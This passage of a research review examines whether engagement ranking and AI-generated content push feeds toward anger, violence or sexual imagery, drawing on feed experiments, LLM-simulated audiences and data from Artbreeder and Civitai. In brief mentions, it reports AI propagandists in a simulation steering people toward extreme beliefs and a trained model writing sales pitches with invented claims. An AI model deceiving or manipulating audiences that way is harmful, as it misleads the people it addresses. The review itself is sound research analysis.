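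At the start, a separate AI judge rated documents that resembled the winners slightly better than average. After 20 rounds, the correlation between resemblance and quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by between 0.018 and 0.107. To check that rewriting alone wasn't responsible, Gao and colleagues reran three of the areas with randomly chosen targets. The correlation hardly changed in two areas, and in the other it fell about a third as much as it had in the original run.

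In CHASE (Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation), quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail, and the documents became hardly more alike, despite the name. Makers got better at imitating winning documents, and resembling a winner became a weaker sign of quality. But the design protected quality, because GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to preserve factual claims and the researchers threw out any rewrite that changed the length by more than half. Makers under real pressure don't face these limits.

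*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews ranking competitions among people, among AI authors, and between the two, and reports that losers tend to imitate the winner, which makes the documents more alike. It also cites evidence that AI rankers favour AI-written text. Researchers now have tools for running many more of these contests. *CSP* (2025) simulates repeated contests, and *RLRF* (2025) trains AI authors on the ranker's feedback while taking their rivals into account. If imitation is the main response to a ranking, a feed should pull makers toward whatever is winning, which may or may not be extreme.

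In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024), the simulated makers are small neural networks that evolve strategies for getting views. AI makers got 80% to 95% of all views, and AI propagandists typically led half of the simulated humans to adopt an extreme belief. However, the researchers had given the AIs faster messaging, faster evolution and more influence on the recommendation algorithm, and had fixed the propagandists' extreme beliefs in advance. The simulation therefore shows how far such advantages might carry a message that somebody already wants to spread.

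### What a simulated audience can stand for

Simulated audiences cost little to run, and they let researchers vary one thing at a time. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, showed real Twitter posts to 13,835 simulated users and compared three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best. They recommend using such tests to choose among designs before a trial with people. That seems about right, because a simulated audience may rank the options correctly even if every absolute number is wrong.

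El and Zou offer the best evidence that simulated audiences agree with people, though only for sales pitches. They showed volunteers pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the volunteers preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. El and Zou overstated the statistical significance by treating the 925 choices as independent, when they came from only 38 people judging the same pitches. The volunteers also didn't know which claims were invented, and nobody tested whether they liked the misleading pitches in particular. The social media results, including the well-known 188.6% figure, haven't been checked against human choices.

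The personas couldn't penalise invented numbers either, because they saw only the two posts and not the article. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and might punish a fabrication. But most viewers on a platform haven't read the article, so this limitation may be less serious. A larger problem is that each persona had to choose one of the posts. People scrolling through a feed mostly choose nothing, and Acerbi's volunteers, who were free not to share, declined to share most stories.

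The greatest weakness of these simulations for this report is probably that the simulated audience has safeguards too. Companies train models like GPT-4o-mini to avoid violent and sexual content, and there is little reason to think that a model playing a bored teenager would choose the bloodier clip as often as some teenagers do. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which simulated social media users drift toward consensus while real platforms are known for conflict. Simulated audiences therefore probably understate any human taste for gore, sex or fights, and a simulation that shows no escalation on those scales is weak evidence of safety. The rise in populist language is stronger evidence of escalation, since it appeared even with an audience that has safeguards.

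The personas also judged text, and they chose between two posts at a time with no memory of earlier ones. Kalimeris and colleagues' result reverses depending on whether repeated exposure increases or reduces people's appetite for what they see, and personas without memory can't show which happens.

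## Field experiments and audits of ranked feeds

Unlike any simulation, Facebook has a record of what more than two billion people reacted to. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a note on how the company decides what to allow. He wrote that Facebook's research suggested that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more on average with posts that come close to the line, even when they later tell the company that they don't like them. In the copy that Facebook (2020) sent to a Dutch working group on misinformation, he applies this to almost every category of content. His examples include photos with revealing clothing or suggestive poses, and posts that are offensive but fall short of hate speech.

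Zuckerberg published very little evidence for this claim. His note came with two curves, which Packt Hub reproduced, showing the natural pattern of engagement and the pattern Facebook wanted instead. He gave no sample, dates or method, and he didn't define closeness to the line or specify whether he meant reactions per view or total reactions. A ranked feed shows posts that get early reactions to more people, so total reactions could rise toward the line partly because of the ranking.

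The most informative detail is that the pattern supposedly reappears wherever Facebook draws the line. This could happen even if breaking a taboo has no special appeal. If people always react a little more to stronger content, like the audience with a constant taste for intensity in the worked example, the posts just short of any line will get the most reactions because they are the strongest ones allowed. If reactions instead peaked at some moderate intensity, the pattern would not appear unless every line Facebook tried was below that peak.

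Zuckerberg told reporters on the day of the note that Facebook would show such "borderline" posts to fewer people, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018). If it did, the natural curve no longer describes what Facebook's users see, so it is better evidence of how people react to posts than of what any feed contains.

### What ranking adds to a feed

Outside researchers have tested part of the claim by comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the latest posts from accounts a person follows. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also used Twitter's data interface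 to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on how partisan readers interpret their opponents.

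In the worked example, people's choices moved the average clip by half a standard deviation at each step, and Twitter's ranking increased the anger in what people saw by about the same amount. This would lead to drift only if people then modelled new posts on the angrier ones. Milli and colleagues took a single snapshot, so they couldn't observe whether that happened.

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but the ranked political tweets clearly less, which fits Zuckerberg's remark about people reacting to things they dislike. When the researchers reordered the same tweets by what people said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. Nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking a feed this way would therefore not remove all hostility, because people say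 they want to see some of it.

The direction of ranking's effect depends on what is measured. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Facebook users then saw less uncivil content, so ranking had been increasing it. But users of both platforms saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so ranking had been reducing it, perhaps because of penalties like the one Zuckerberg announced.

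Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared about 268,500 posts from each of the chronological and ranked feeds on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023. Political activists' posts made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the ranked one, while entertainment accounts' posts made up 42.4% and 51.6%. News organisations' share was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. Ranking by engagement replaced some news with both politics and entertainment, which is hard to describe as a move toward either extremes or blandness.

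One result seems to contradict the borderline curve. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an exploratory analysis in which political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This may be because X had already ranked the feed in the study. A mild post has to be about as engaging as a hostile one to get a slot, so the posts people see will draw similar reactions even if, as the curve predicts, hostile posts draw more overall.

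These researchers scored anger, hostility, incivility and political content. There is much less evidence from real feeds on sexual images. It consists of Zuckerberg's remark about suggestive photos and the Facebook test in which Kalimeris and colleagues cut the scores of borderline-nudity videos. None of the experiments in this section tested whether ranking favours bloodier videos.

### Why experiments on viewers disagree

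Feeds could also change the viewers. Kalimeris and colleagues' theorem assumes that exposure strengthens a viewer's leaning, and if hostile posts make people more hostile, those people may then reward more hostile posts. Most researchers have measured this change as affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing political party, typically by asking people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

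*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For one group, the researchers cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. Over three months, this group saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably.

Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect. They used a language model to score the political posts in 1,256 people's X feeds for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile expression, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, they spent a week moving hostile posts down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. Feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees among people shown fewer hostile posts and cooled by 2.5 among those shown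 more. The similar effects are odd, because exposure fell by 91% in the first group and rose by only 23% in the second. The margins of error were about two degrees either way, so the experiment can't show how feelings vary with the amount of exposure.

The largest of these tests on X ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. The two most effective were a feed that added posts from credible news outlets and a feed that ranked constructive posts higher and insults and outrage lower. Ranking constructive posts higher had no significant effect by itself.

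| Study | Platform and length | What the study changed or compared | Effect on viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, one snapshot | Ranked and chronological tweets | Worse opinion of the other side right after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 3 months | Less from like-minded sources | No detectable change |
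| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | Policy views moved right when on, no change when off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | About 2 degrees colder or warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The experiments' precision explains the split between positive and null results better than their length does, since effects appeared after ten days and after six months but not after three months. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, while the overall effect in the ranking challenge was 0.027, less than a quarter as large. The two results are compatible, and both imply that the effects are small.

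The experiments also targeted different posts. Demoting everything from like-minded friends and pages mostly demotes non-political posts, because political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained at least some politics and moved only the hostile posts.

It also matters whether an experiment turns ranking on or off. Gauthier and colleagues followed 4,965 X users. When people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, their views on policy and current events shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. The views of those who switched the other way didn't change. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Another possible explanation is that people who had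 chosen the chronological feed differ from the rest in ways that the survey missed. If the first explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor approximation of a world without ranking, because ranking has already influenced whom people follow. Turning off ranking for three months, as on Facebook and Instagram, would then understate its effect over several years.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. On X, people's policy views changed but their dislike of the other party did not. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people reported more anger and sadness when asked while scrolling, but not in a survey afterwards. None of these outcomes measured whether people came to want stronger posts, which is what the theorem is about.

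Finally, all six studies observed viewers, and none could detect a response from content creators. A politician or comedian has no reason to write differently because a few thousand volunteers see a reordered feed.

### YouTube and viewers' own choices

Some critics of YouTube say that each video it recommends is a little more radical than the last. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues tested this claim in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), using 100,000 automated viewers, known as sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece and then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

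On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the far-right viewers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the far-left viewers. Haroon and colleagues call these increases small. But the averages cover only videos in each viewer's own category, which on the right runs from 0.6 to 1, so they could not change much. The share of recommendations from conspiracy, extremist and other problematic channels grew as the viewers kept watching, but never exceeded 2.5%.

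Even so, about a third of the viewers saw at least one such recommendation, which is roughly what a 2% chance on each of 20 videos would produce. A feed can therefore expose a large part of its audience to a rare kind of content without drifting toward it.

Studies of real viewers attribute less influence to recommendations. Haroon and colleagues summarise a study of browsing records by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations were driving attention to radical content. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Unlike people, sock puppets watch whatever is recommended next, a difference that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced in simulation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) argues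 similarly that experiments that force people to watch a video measure the effect of the videos supplied but ignore what viewers would have picked.

This evidence weakens the idea that recommendations push unwilling viewers toward extremes. Viewers' choices may still depend on ranking, because a recommendation may have led them to subscribe, as apparently happened with follows on X. The evidence may also apply only to politics, as may Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation.

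A feed can lean left or right while staying moderate, so audits of political lean don't measure extremity, though they are sometimes quoted as evidence of it. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) studied YouTube's recommendations with 360 bots, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) investigated a skew toward the Republicans. Since the lean differs between platforms, it is unlikely to be a general result of ranking by engagement.

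### Whether makers follow

Zuckerberg wanted to penalise borderline posts because creators would otherwise have an incentive to produce them. This half of his argument matters more for drift, but there is little direct evidence on it. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) came closest by studying creators and viewers together in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*.

Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later about race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. They classed people as more extreme if their willingness to support illegal or violent action rose sharply on at least one issue. After excluding people who had watched few videos, they compared 52 such viewers with 286 whose views had stayed much the same. Channels especially popular with the 52 used 39.8% more angry language than the comparison channels.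 However, 70% of them covered news and politics, against 34% of the comparison channels, so much of the gap could come from subject matter, because the measure counts words and a report on a war, for example, will contain many angry ones.

The study used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another, to see whether uploads or viewing changed first. In the group that became more extreme, angrier uploads predicted angrier viewing about three days later, and angrier viewing also predicted angrier uploads. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop between creators and audiences.

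The evidence is weak, though. Chandio and Nithyanand ran 24 such tests, of which six were significant, and for each test they reported the time lag with the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fell within the year, and news that big could raise anger in uploads and in viewing at slightly different times without either causing the other. The 52 people also can't influence Fox News or CNN by themselves, so they have to stand in for a much larger audience. Over the same year, anger fell in what these 52 people watched and rose in what people with unchanged views watched, which doesn't fit a steady escalation of an individual's diet.

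If creators adapt their posts to what ranking rewards, comparisons with chronological feeds understate the effect of ranking. As Milli and colleagues point out, the chronological feed also contains posts by people who have learned what gets reactions. To settle this, an experiment would have to change the ranking for a whole region or language, so that creators there noticed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't do this.

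### AI items in feeds, and the attention they get

These experiments all concern posts that people mostly made by hand. Figures on AI-generated items are newer and cruder, and the best-known one comes from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools and so has an interest in the subject. Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos the account was shown. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 294 of them (59%) were "slop", about three times the proportion on YouTube. Kapwing's definition covers videos with obviously AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices.

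That figure comes from one account, before TikTok had learned anything about its owner. Somebody who skips AI videos for a week may see far fewer. The definition also misses AI videos that pass as filmed ones, and it includes some made from ordinary footage. The figure doesn't measure how many AI videos people upload or how long anyone watches them.

The gap between supply and attention is easier to see in music. The streaming service Deezer has reported that fully AI-generated tracks make up a large share of its daily uploads but only about 1 to 3% of streams. It also judged up to 85% of those tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning nobody was really listening. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks would be well under 1% of all streams.

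The gap exists partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. The comparison is also between one day's uploads and streams of everything that musicians have recorded over decades, and most new songs by people presumably get few listeners too. The figures therefore don't prove that audiences reject AI music, but they do show that an enormous supply can exist with hardly any audience when a platform chooses not to promote it. New TikTok accounts are nearly the opposite case, because the feed promotes AI videos before users have asked for them.

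Neither company scored anything for extremity, so a feed would count as 59% slop whether the slop showed talking fruit or mutilated bodies.

The evidence on whether audiences tire of such content is indirect. AI football videos drew less engagement when reposted than when they first appeared. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, people reacted to a larger share of what remained, which could mean they had been seeing more than they wanted. But Facebook's ranking may also have kept the most engaging posts.

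On X, people with the altered feeds in the ranking challenge spent 0.32 more minutes a day on the site, so the company's own ranking did not maximize their time there. On Facebook and Reddit they spent slightly less time, and across the three platforms they reported somewhat worse experiences. Fatigue would show up more clearly if the same people reacted less often to the same kind of post month after month. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million reactions to posts and comments over six months, which might be enough to look for this decline.

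## Records from platforms built on remixing

The feed experiments recorded how people reacted to posts but not what they then made from them. Sites built around remixing keep some record of this, and researchers have studied two of them closely. On Artbreeder, people use a generator to blend and alter pictures, which seem to have grown slightly simpler and more typical over time. On Civitai, people share image generators they have customised, along with the pictures they make. The share of those pictures that the site rates unsafe for work almost doubled in two years. The two findings concern different properties, so both could be true of one site.

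### Remix parties on Artbreeder

Since April 2024, Artbreeder has held a daily "remix party". The site posts one picture, and users remix it or other users' entries, with instructions to keep some aspect of the original and add a twist. A remix can combine several pictures with a text prompt, and each picture can be remixed any number of times, so lineages branch and rejoin, unlike the linear chains used in laboratory experiments. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) analysed 130,882 pictures from 368 parties over 13 months, or about 356 per party.

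To measure novelty, the researchers used the OpenCLIP model to turn each picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They trained a second model on half of the parties to estimate how probable a list was, then scored the pictures from the other half. A picture is novel if the second model gives it a low probability. This captures "extreme" in the sense of unusual, so a garbled picture would score as high as an inspired one. Complexity is the number of separate regions that Meta's Segment Anything model finds in a picture, so a crowded market would score higher than a face on a plain background. Neither score measures how violent or sexual a picture is.

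Remixes inherit a good deal of their novelty and complexity from their sources. If the source was one standard deviation more novel than average, the remix was about 0.46 standard deviations more novel, and the figure for complexity was 0.44. Both are below one, like the carry-over of negativity in Jagiello and Hills's chains, so the descendants of an unusual picture return toward the ordinary unless people keep adding unusual material. Unusual text prompts made remixes more novel, while combining more pictures made them less novel. In the worked example's terms, the pull toward the usual is more than a half at every step, although errors in measuring novelty would make it look stronger than it is.

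Youngblood and colleagues also report that pictures became less novel, less complex and closer together as a party went on and as lineages grew deeper, but their estimates support only part of this. Later entries were less novel and less complex, but only by 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Over a whole party that comes to roughly 0.04 standard deviations, too little to notice by eye. Depth, the number of steps from the opening picture, had no clear effect on novelty, and deeper pictures were slightly more complex. The largest effect of depth, though still a small one, was that remixes stayed closer to their sources.

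These estimates hold the source's novelty constant, so they show what depth adds beyond what pictures inherit from their source. If a party opened with an unusual picture, its descendants could become more ordinary through imperfect inheritance alone, and the estimate for depth would still be zero. The paper doesn't report average novelty at each step, which would show whether that happened. The researchers suspect that larger parties made simpler pictures because their lineages are longer, giving simplification more time to build up, but their model already accounts for depth, and greater depth went with more complexity.

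The named attractors, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, were identified by looking over a map of the pictures, not by a test. They are ordinary on Artbreeder, though a newcomer would find them strange.

### Being liked and being remixed

Laboratory chains can't separate what people admire from what they build on, because each person has to work with whatever they receive. Artbreeder records likes and remixes for every entry, and the pictures that drew more likes differed from those that drew more remixes. The percentages below show the difference in each count for pictures that scored one standard deviation higher on a property, with the other properties held constant.

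| Property of the picture | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| More novel | 4% more | 1% fewer |
| More complex | No clear difference | 7% fewer |
| Further from its own sources | 1% fewer | 4% more |

Selection through likes therefore favors novel pictures, while selection through remixes favors less novel ones. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that people choose simpler pictures to remix because those are easier to change, and compare them to drum breaks, which hip-hop producers often sample because a bare rhythm leaves room for other sounds. This fits the earlier guess that a dull clip with an obvious slot to fill can be ideal for remixing. The preference might also be tactical, if users start from themes they know will do well, and the instruction to keep some aspect of the original may steer them away from very odd pictures.

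The last row of the table shows that remixers preferred pictures that had moved further from their sources, as long as the result was simple and fairly typical of the site. This only partly fits the idea that remixers want familiar material.

All of these effects are tiny. The effect of novelty on remixes is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 2.2% fewer remixes. The full model, which includes time of entry and party size, explains 9% of the variance in remixes, compared with 43% for likes. Some of the unexplained variance in remixes is chance, since a typical entry gets few of them. Timing mattered far more than content. Pictures entered one standard deviation later got about 35% fewer remixes, presumably because fewer people were left to see and use them.

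These estimates can go straight into the worked example, because the researchers' model has the same form, in which the chance of being picked is proportional to $e^{bz}$. The example set the taste for intensity, *b*, at 0.5. On Artbreeder, the equivalent taste was −0.012 for novelty and −0.070 for complexity. With the pull measured above, people's choice of what to remix would lower the settling point for novelty by about 0.01 standard deviations. If people had chosen what to remix by the tastes that guided their likes, the settling point would be 0.03 higher instead. Neither amounts to drift that anyone would care about. (The estimates hold other properties constant, so the total effect of choosing could be somewhat larger or smaller.)

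If a ranked feed repeated these effects over five rounds, a 4% edge in likes would grow to 22%, and a 7% penalty in remixes would grow to 30%. A company that ranks by likes would get a somewhat odder feed than one that ranks by remixes. Whether the same split exists for violence or nudity is unknown, but it easily could, since many people might watch a fight that very few would want to put themselves in.

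### Civitai's rising share

Civitai is closer to what people fear about engagement-driven remixing. Its users post pictures, but they mostly share the means of making more. About 94% of the models on the site are adapters, small add-on files that let a general image generator produce a new style, body type, character or person. The site's records for November 2022 to December 2024 cover 40,630,560 pictures. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted how many of them were unsafe for work each month.

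| Month | Pictures posted | Rated unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 11,051 | 41.3% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 33,907 | 51.4% |
| September 2023 | 339,205 | 176,758 | 52.1% |
| March 2024 | 1,328,061 | 863,795 | 65.0% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 2,358,802 | 79.5% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 4,405,664 | 79.5% |

The well-known rise from 41% to 80% in two years was uneven. Ten points of it came in a single month at the start, when the site was small. The share then stayed near 50% until September 2023, rose by 27 points over the next nine months, and leveled off.

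The monthly number of unsafe pictures grew about 400-fold between January 2023 and December 2024, mostly because the total number of pictures grew 207-fold. The unsafe share almost doubled, while the number of safe pictures grew about 72-fold.

Wagner and Cetinic also define "unsafe" broadly, as any picture rated above PG on Civitai's scale of PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX, which loosely follows American film ratings. According to the site's guide, PG-13 includes revealing clothing, violence and light gore, so a swordfight or a woman in a bikini counts as unsafe. The share of unsafe pictures therefore can't show whether those pictures became more explicit, and it combines sex and violence in one number.

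There is some evidence of selection. Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2024 study by Yiluo Wei and colleagues, which found that unsafe pictures on Civitai got more engagement than safe ones. Selection on the site also affects which generators people use. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded standalone generators the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This contrast was stronger than in the general-purpose models from which most of the ten derive. The test was small and used the same random starting point for each generator, but it suggests that Civitai's users had spread generators whose usual output, *a* in the worked example, was already high on a scale of sexual explicitness. A chain experiment on the original model would miss this, because people are already using a different generator when they start remixing.

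### What Buzz pays for

Civitai has a currency called Buzz. A thousand Buzz cost a dollar, and users spend it on making pictures, tipping creators and paid requests, which the site calls bounties. Wagner and Cetinic argue that these rewards, together with votes on which models to feature, favour whatever attracts the most engagement and so push the site toward harmful content. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't compare creators who earned Buzz with those who didn't, or the site before and after it introduced a reward, so the records can't show how much Buzz contributed.

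The paid requests are a more direct test, since each one describes what somebody wanted enough to pay for. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected the 4,847 requests that were publicly available from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. About 48% were for unsafe content, defined here as content rated R or above, or an explicit request in the text. The weekly share rose steadily, passed half by September 2024 and kept rising, although the share of unsafe pictures on the site had stopped rising by then. Perhaps demand was still moving toward stronger material within the unsafe category, a shift that would show up only under the stricter definition. Requests are also a much smaller and more unusual sample than pictures, and the top fifth of requesters posted about half of them.

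Unsafe requests paid only slightly more than safe ones, averaging $6.00 against $5.30, with a spread of about $10 in each group. The two kinds brought in nearly the same total, $13,800 and $13,500. Ghosh and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because some requesters also paid people outside the system. Even so, a market of under $30,000 is unlikely to have had much influence on the nearly 39 million pictures that users posted between October 2023 and December 2024. It could matter more through adapters, which made up 62% of requests, because anyone who downloads one can use it to make any number of pictures.

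Ratings can also miss content that is extreme because it breaks rules. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, of which at least 289 were for women and 299 counted as safe. An adapter that reproduces an actress's face may have a modest sample picture and still be used to make pornography of her. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some remained on the site.

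The site has changed a great deal since these records end, largely under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and decided to stop paying for content that shows real people. It still lost its card processor in May 2025, and users could no longer buy Buzz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, it banned all models that imitate real people. Wagner and Cetinic cite reporting that about 5,000 of them then appeared on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models.

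TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* explains that Civitai split into two sites in April 2026, keeping safe content at the original address and moving mature content to civitai.red. Paid work continues, and in November 2026 the company added a service for commissioning creators that holds the user's Buzz until the user accepts the result, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Anyone extending the monthly series past the split would have to combine data from both sites, because the move alone would make the share of mature images on the original site appear to collapse.

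### What else could have raised the share

Wagner and Cetinic describe the rise as a sign of a self-reinforcing loop. Such a loop could produce it, but so could several other changes, and the shape of the curve provides some evidence about each.

The simplest alternative explanation is that new users arrived with different tastes. Civitai grew from about 860 new pictures a day in January 2023 to 179,000 in December 2024, so most of the later pictures probably came from people who weren't there at the start. Between September 2023 and June 2024, when the unsafe share was climbing, 83% of the additional pictures were unsafe. If existing users had kept posting as before and 83% of newcomers' pictures had been unsafe, the overall share would have risen from 52% to 79.5% without anyone's taste changing. The records contain usernames and dates, so researchers could check this by following the accounts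 that were already active in September 2023. If the unsafe share rose within those accounts, newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

Departures probably mattered less. Monthly safe pictures rose from about 162,000 to 610,000 over the same nine months, so people leaving because they disliked the site's direction didn't reduce the number of safe pictures, though they may have slowed that growth.

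De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) point out in *Civiverse* that services such as DALL-E and Adobe Firefly strictly limit explicit images, which may send people who want them to open alternatives. Civitai's share of explicit content would then partly reflect other companies' restrictions. This explains a high share more easily than a sudden rise in late 2023 and early 2024, which would require rules elsewhere to have tightened or become better known at that time. Restrictions can also lower a platform's own share. 404 Media reports in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic models and posts under pressure from payment companies, so a later count there might show a fall even if nobody's preferences had changed.

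New generators are a good candidate for explaining the rise in the unsafe share, but Flux, the one that drew the most attention, is not. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people made models of real individuals faster after the release of Flux, a strong open image generator, in August 2024. By then the unsafe share had already levelled off. In the month Flux came out, safe pictures increased by 28% and unsafe ones by 9%, so if Flux affected the mix at all, it slightly lowered the unsafe share. A more likely explanation is Pony Diffusion, a family of generators that *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes, in a passage about explicit cartoon videos, as specialising in unrealistic character art. It was common enough by April 2024 that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues had to remove its quality tags from the prompts they studied. Nobody has published the unsafe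 share for each generator, although the records list which one made each picture.

Civitai may also have changed how it rates pictures. It uses Amazon's image-recognition service, other automatic classifiers and human reviewers, and a stricter standard in any of them would raise the share rated unsafe at once. Automatic classifiers mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, but a change in the mix of subjects can't explain the climb, because the ratio of women to men stayed around six to one from the spring of 2023 in a sample that Wagner and Cetinic took from every month. The unsafe share rose for both women and men. Among pictures of men it was mostly between a quarter and a half in 2023 and about three-quarters in late 2024, though the sample contains only about four to eleven men for each of the first four months. A stricter classifier would produce a rise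 across such different subjects, but so could image generators or users becoming more explicit.

An earlier dataset probably can't show whether Civitai later re-rated old pictures. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues had already collected data for October 2023 to April 2024, and their monthly shares almost exactly match the later study's. That would be evidence against re-rating if the later researchers had downloaded everything again. But the number of pictures is also identical in four of the seven months, which is unlikely after a new download, since users delete pictures. The later researchers probably reused the earlier records, in which case the match doesn't show that the ratings stayed the same. Even with a new download, the comparison couldn't reveal a stricter standard that applied only to new pictures.

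The evidence from outside Civitai is also limited. Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings of the pictures attached to requests with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The two agreed on whether a request was unsafe 77% of the time, and 84% if an R rating counted as safe, so Civitai's ratings were stricter. They made the comparison once for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether Civitai's standard changed.

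The share of explicit pictures stayed flat for about seven months, climbed for nine and then stayed flat for six more. A constant taste for such pictures would most likely have made the share rise from the site's launch and slow as it neared a ceiling. The actual pattern looks more like the result of a change in something specific, such as the generators, the users or the ratings. The feedback loop may still have helped determine where the share leveled off.

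### Other sites with AI pictures

Nobody seems to have documented a site for AI pictures where the proportion of unsafe pictures stayed flat for years, to compare with Civitai. The longest flat stretches on record are from Civitai itself. Between February and September 2023, the number of pictures posted there each month grew fivefold while the unsafe proportion hardly changed, so growth and engagement alone weren't enough to raise it.

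The best-documented comparison comes from Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site that has required users to label AI pictures since October 2022. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, studied 15.2 million works from 2022 and 2023. After AI pictures arrived, the share of adult works rose from about 20% a month to over 30%, and by December 2023 AI had made more than half of the adult works. The total number of new works had also grown by roughly 40%, so human artists were probably posting about as many adult works as before, not drifting toward adult content. AI pictures, many of them from accounts less than a year old, added to what those artists were already posting. This is the best evidence that a change in who is posting, and with what tools, can raise the share of adult works without any gradual escalation.

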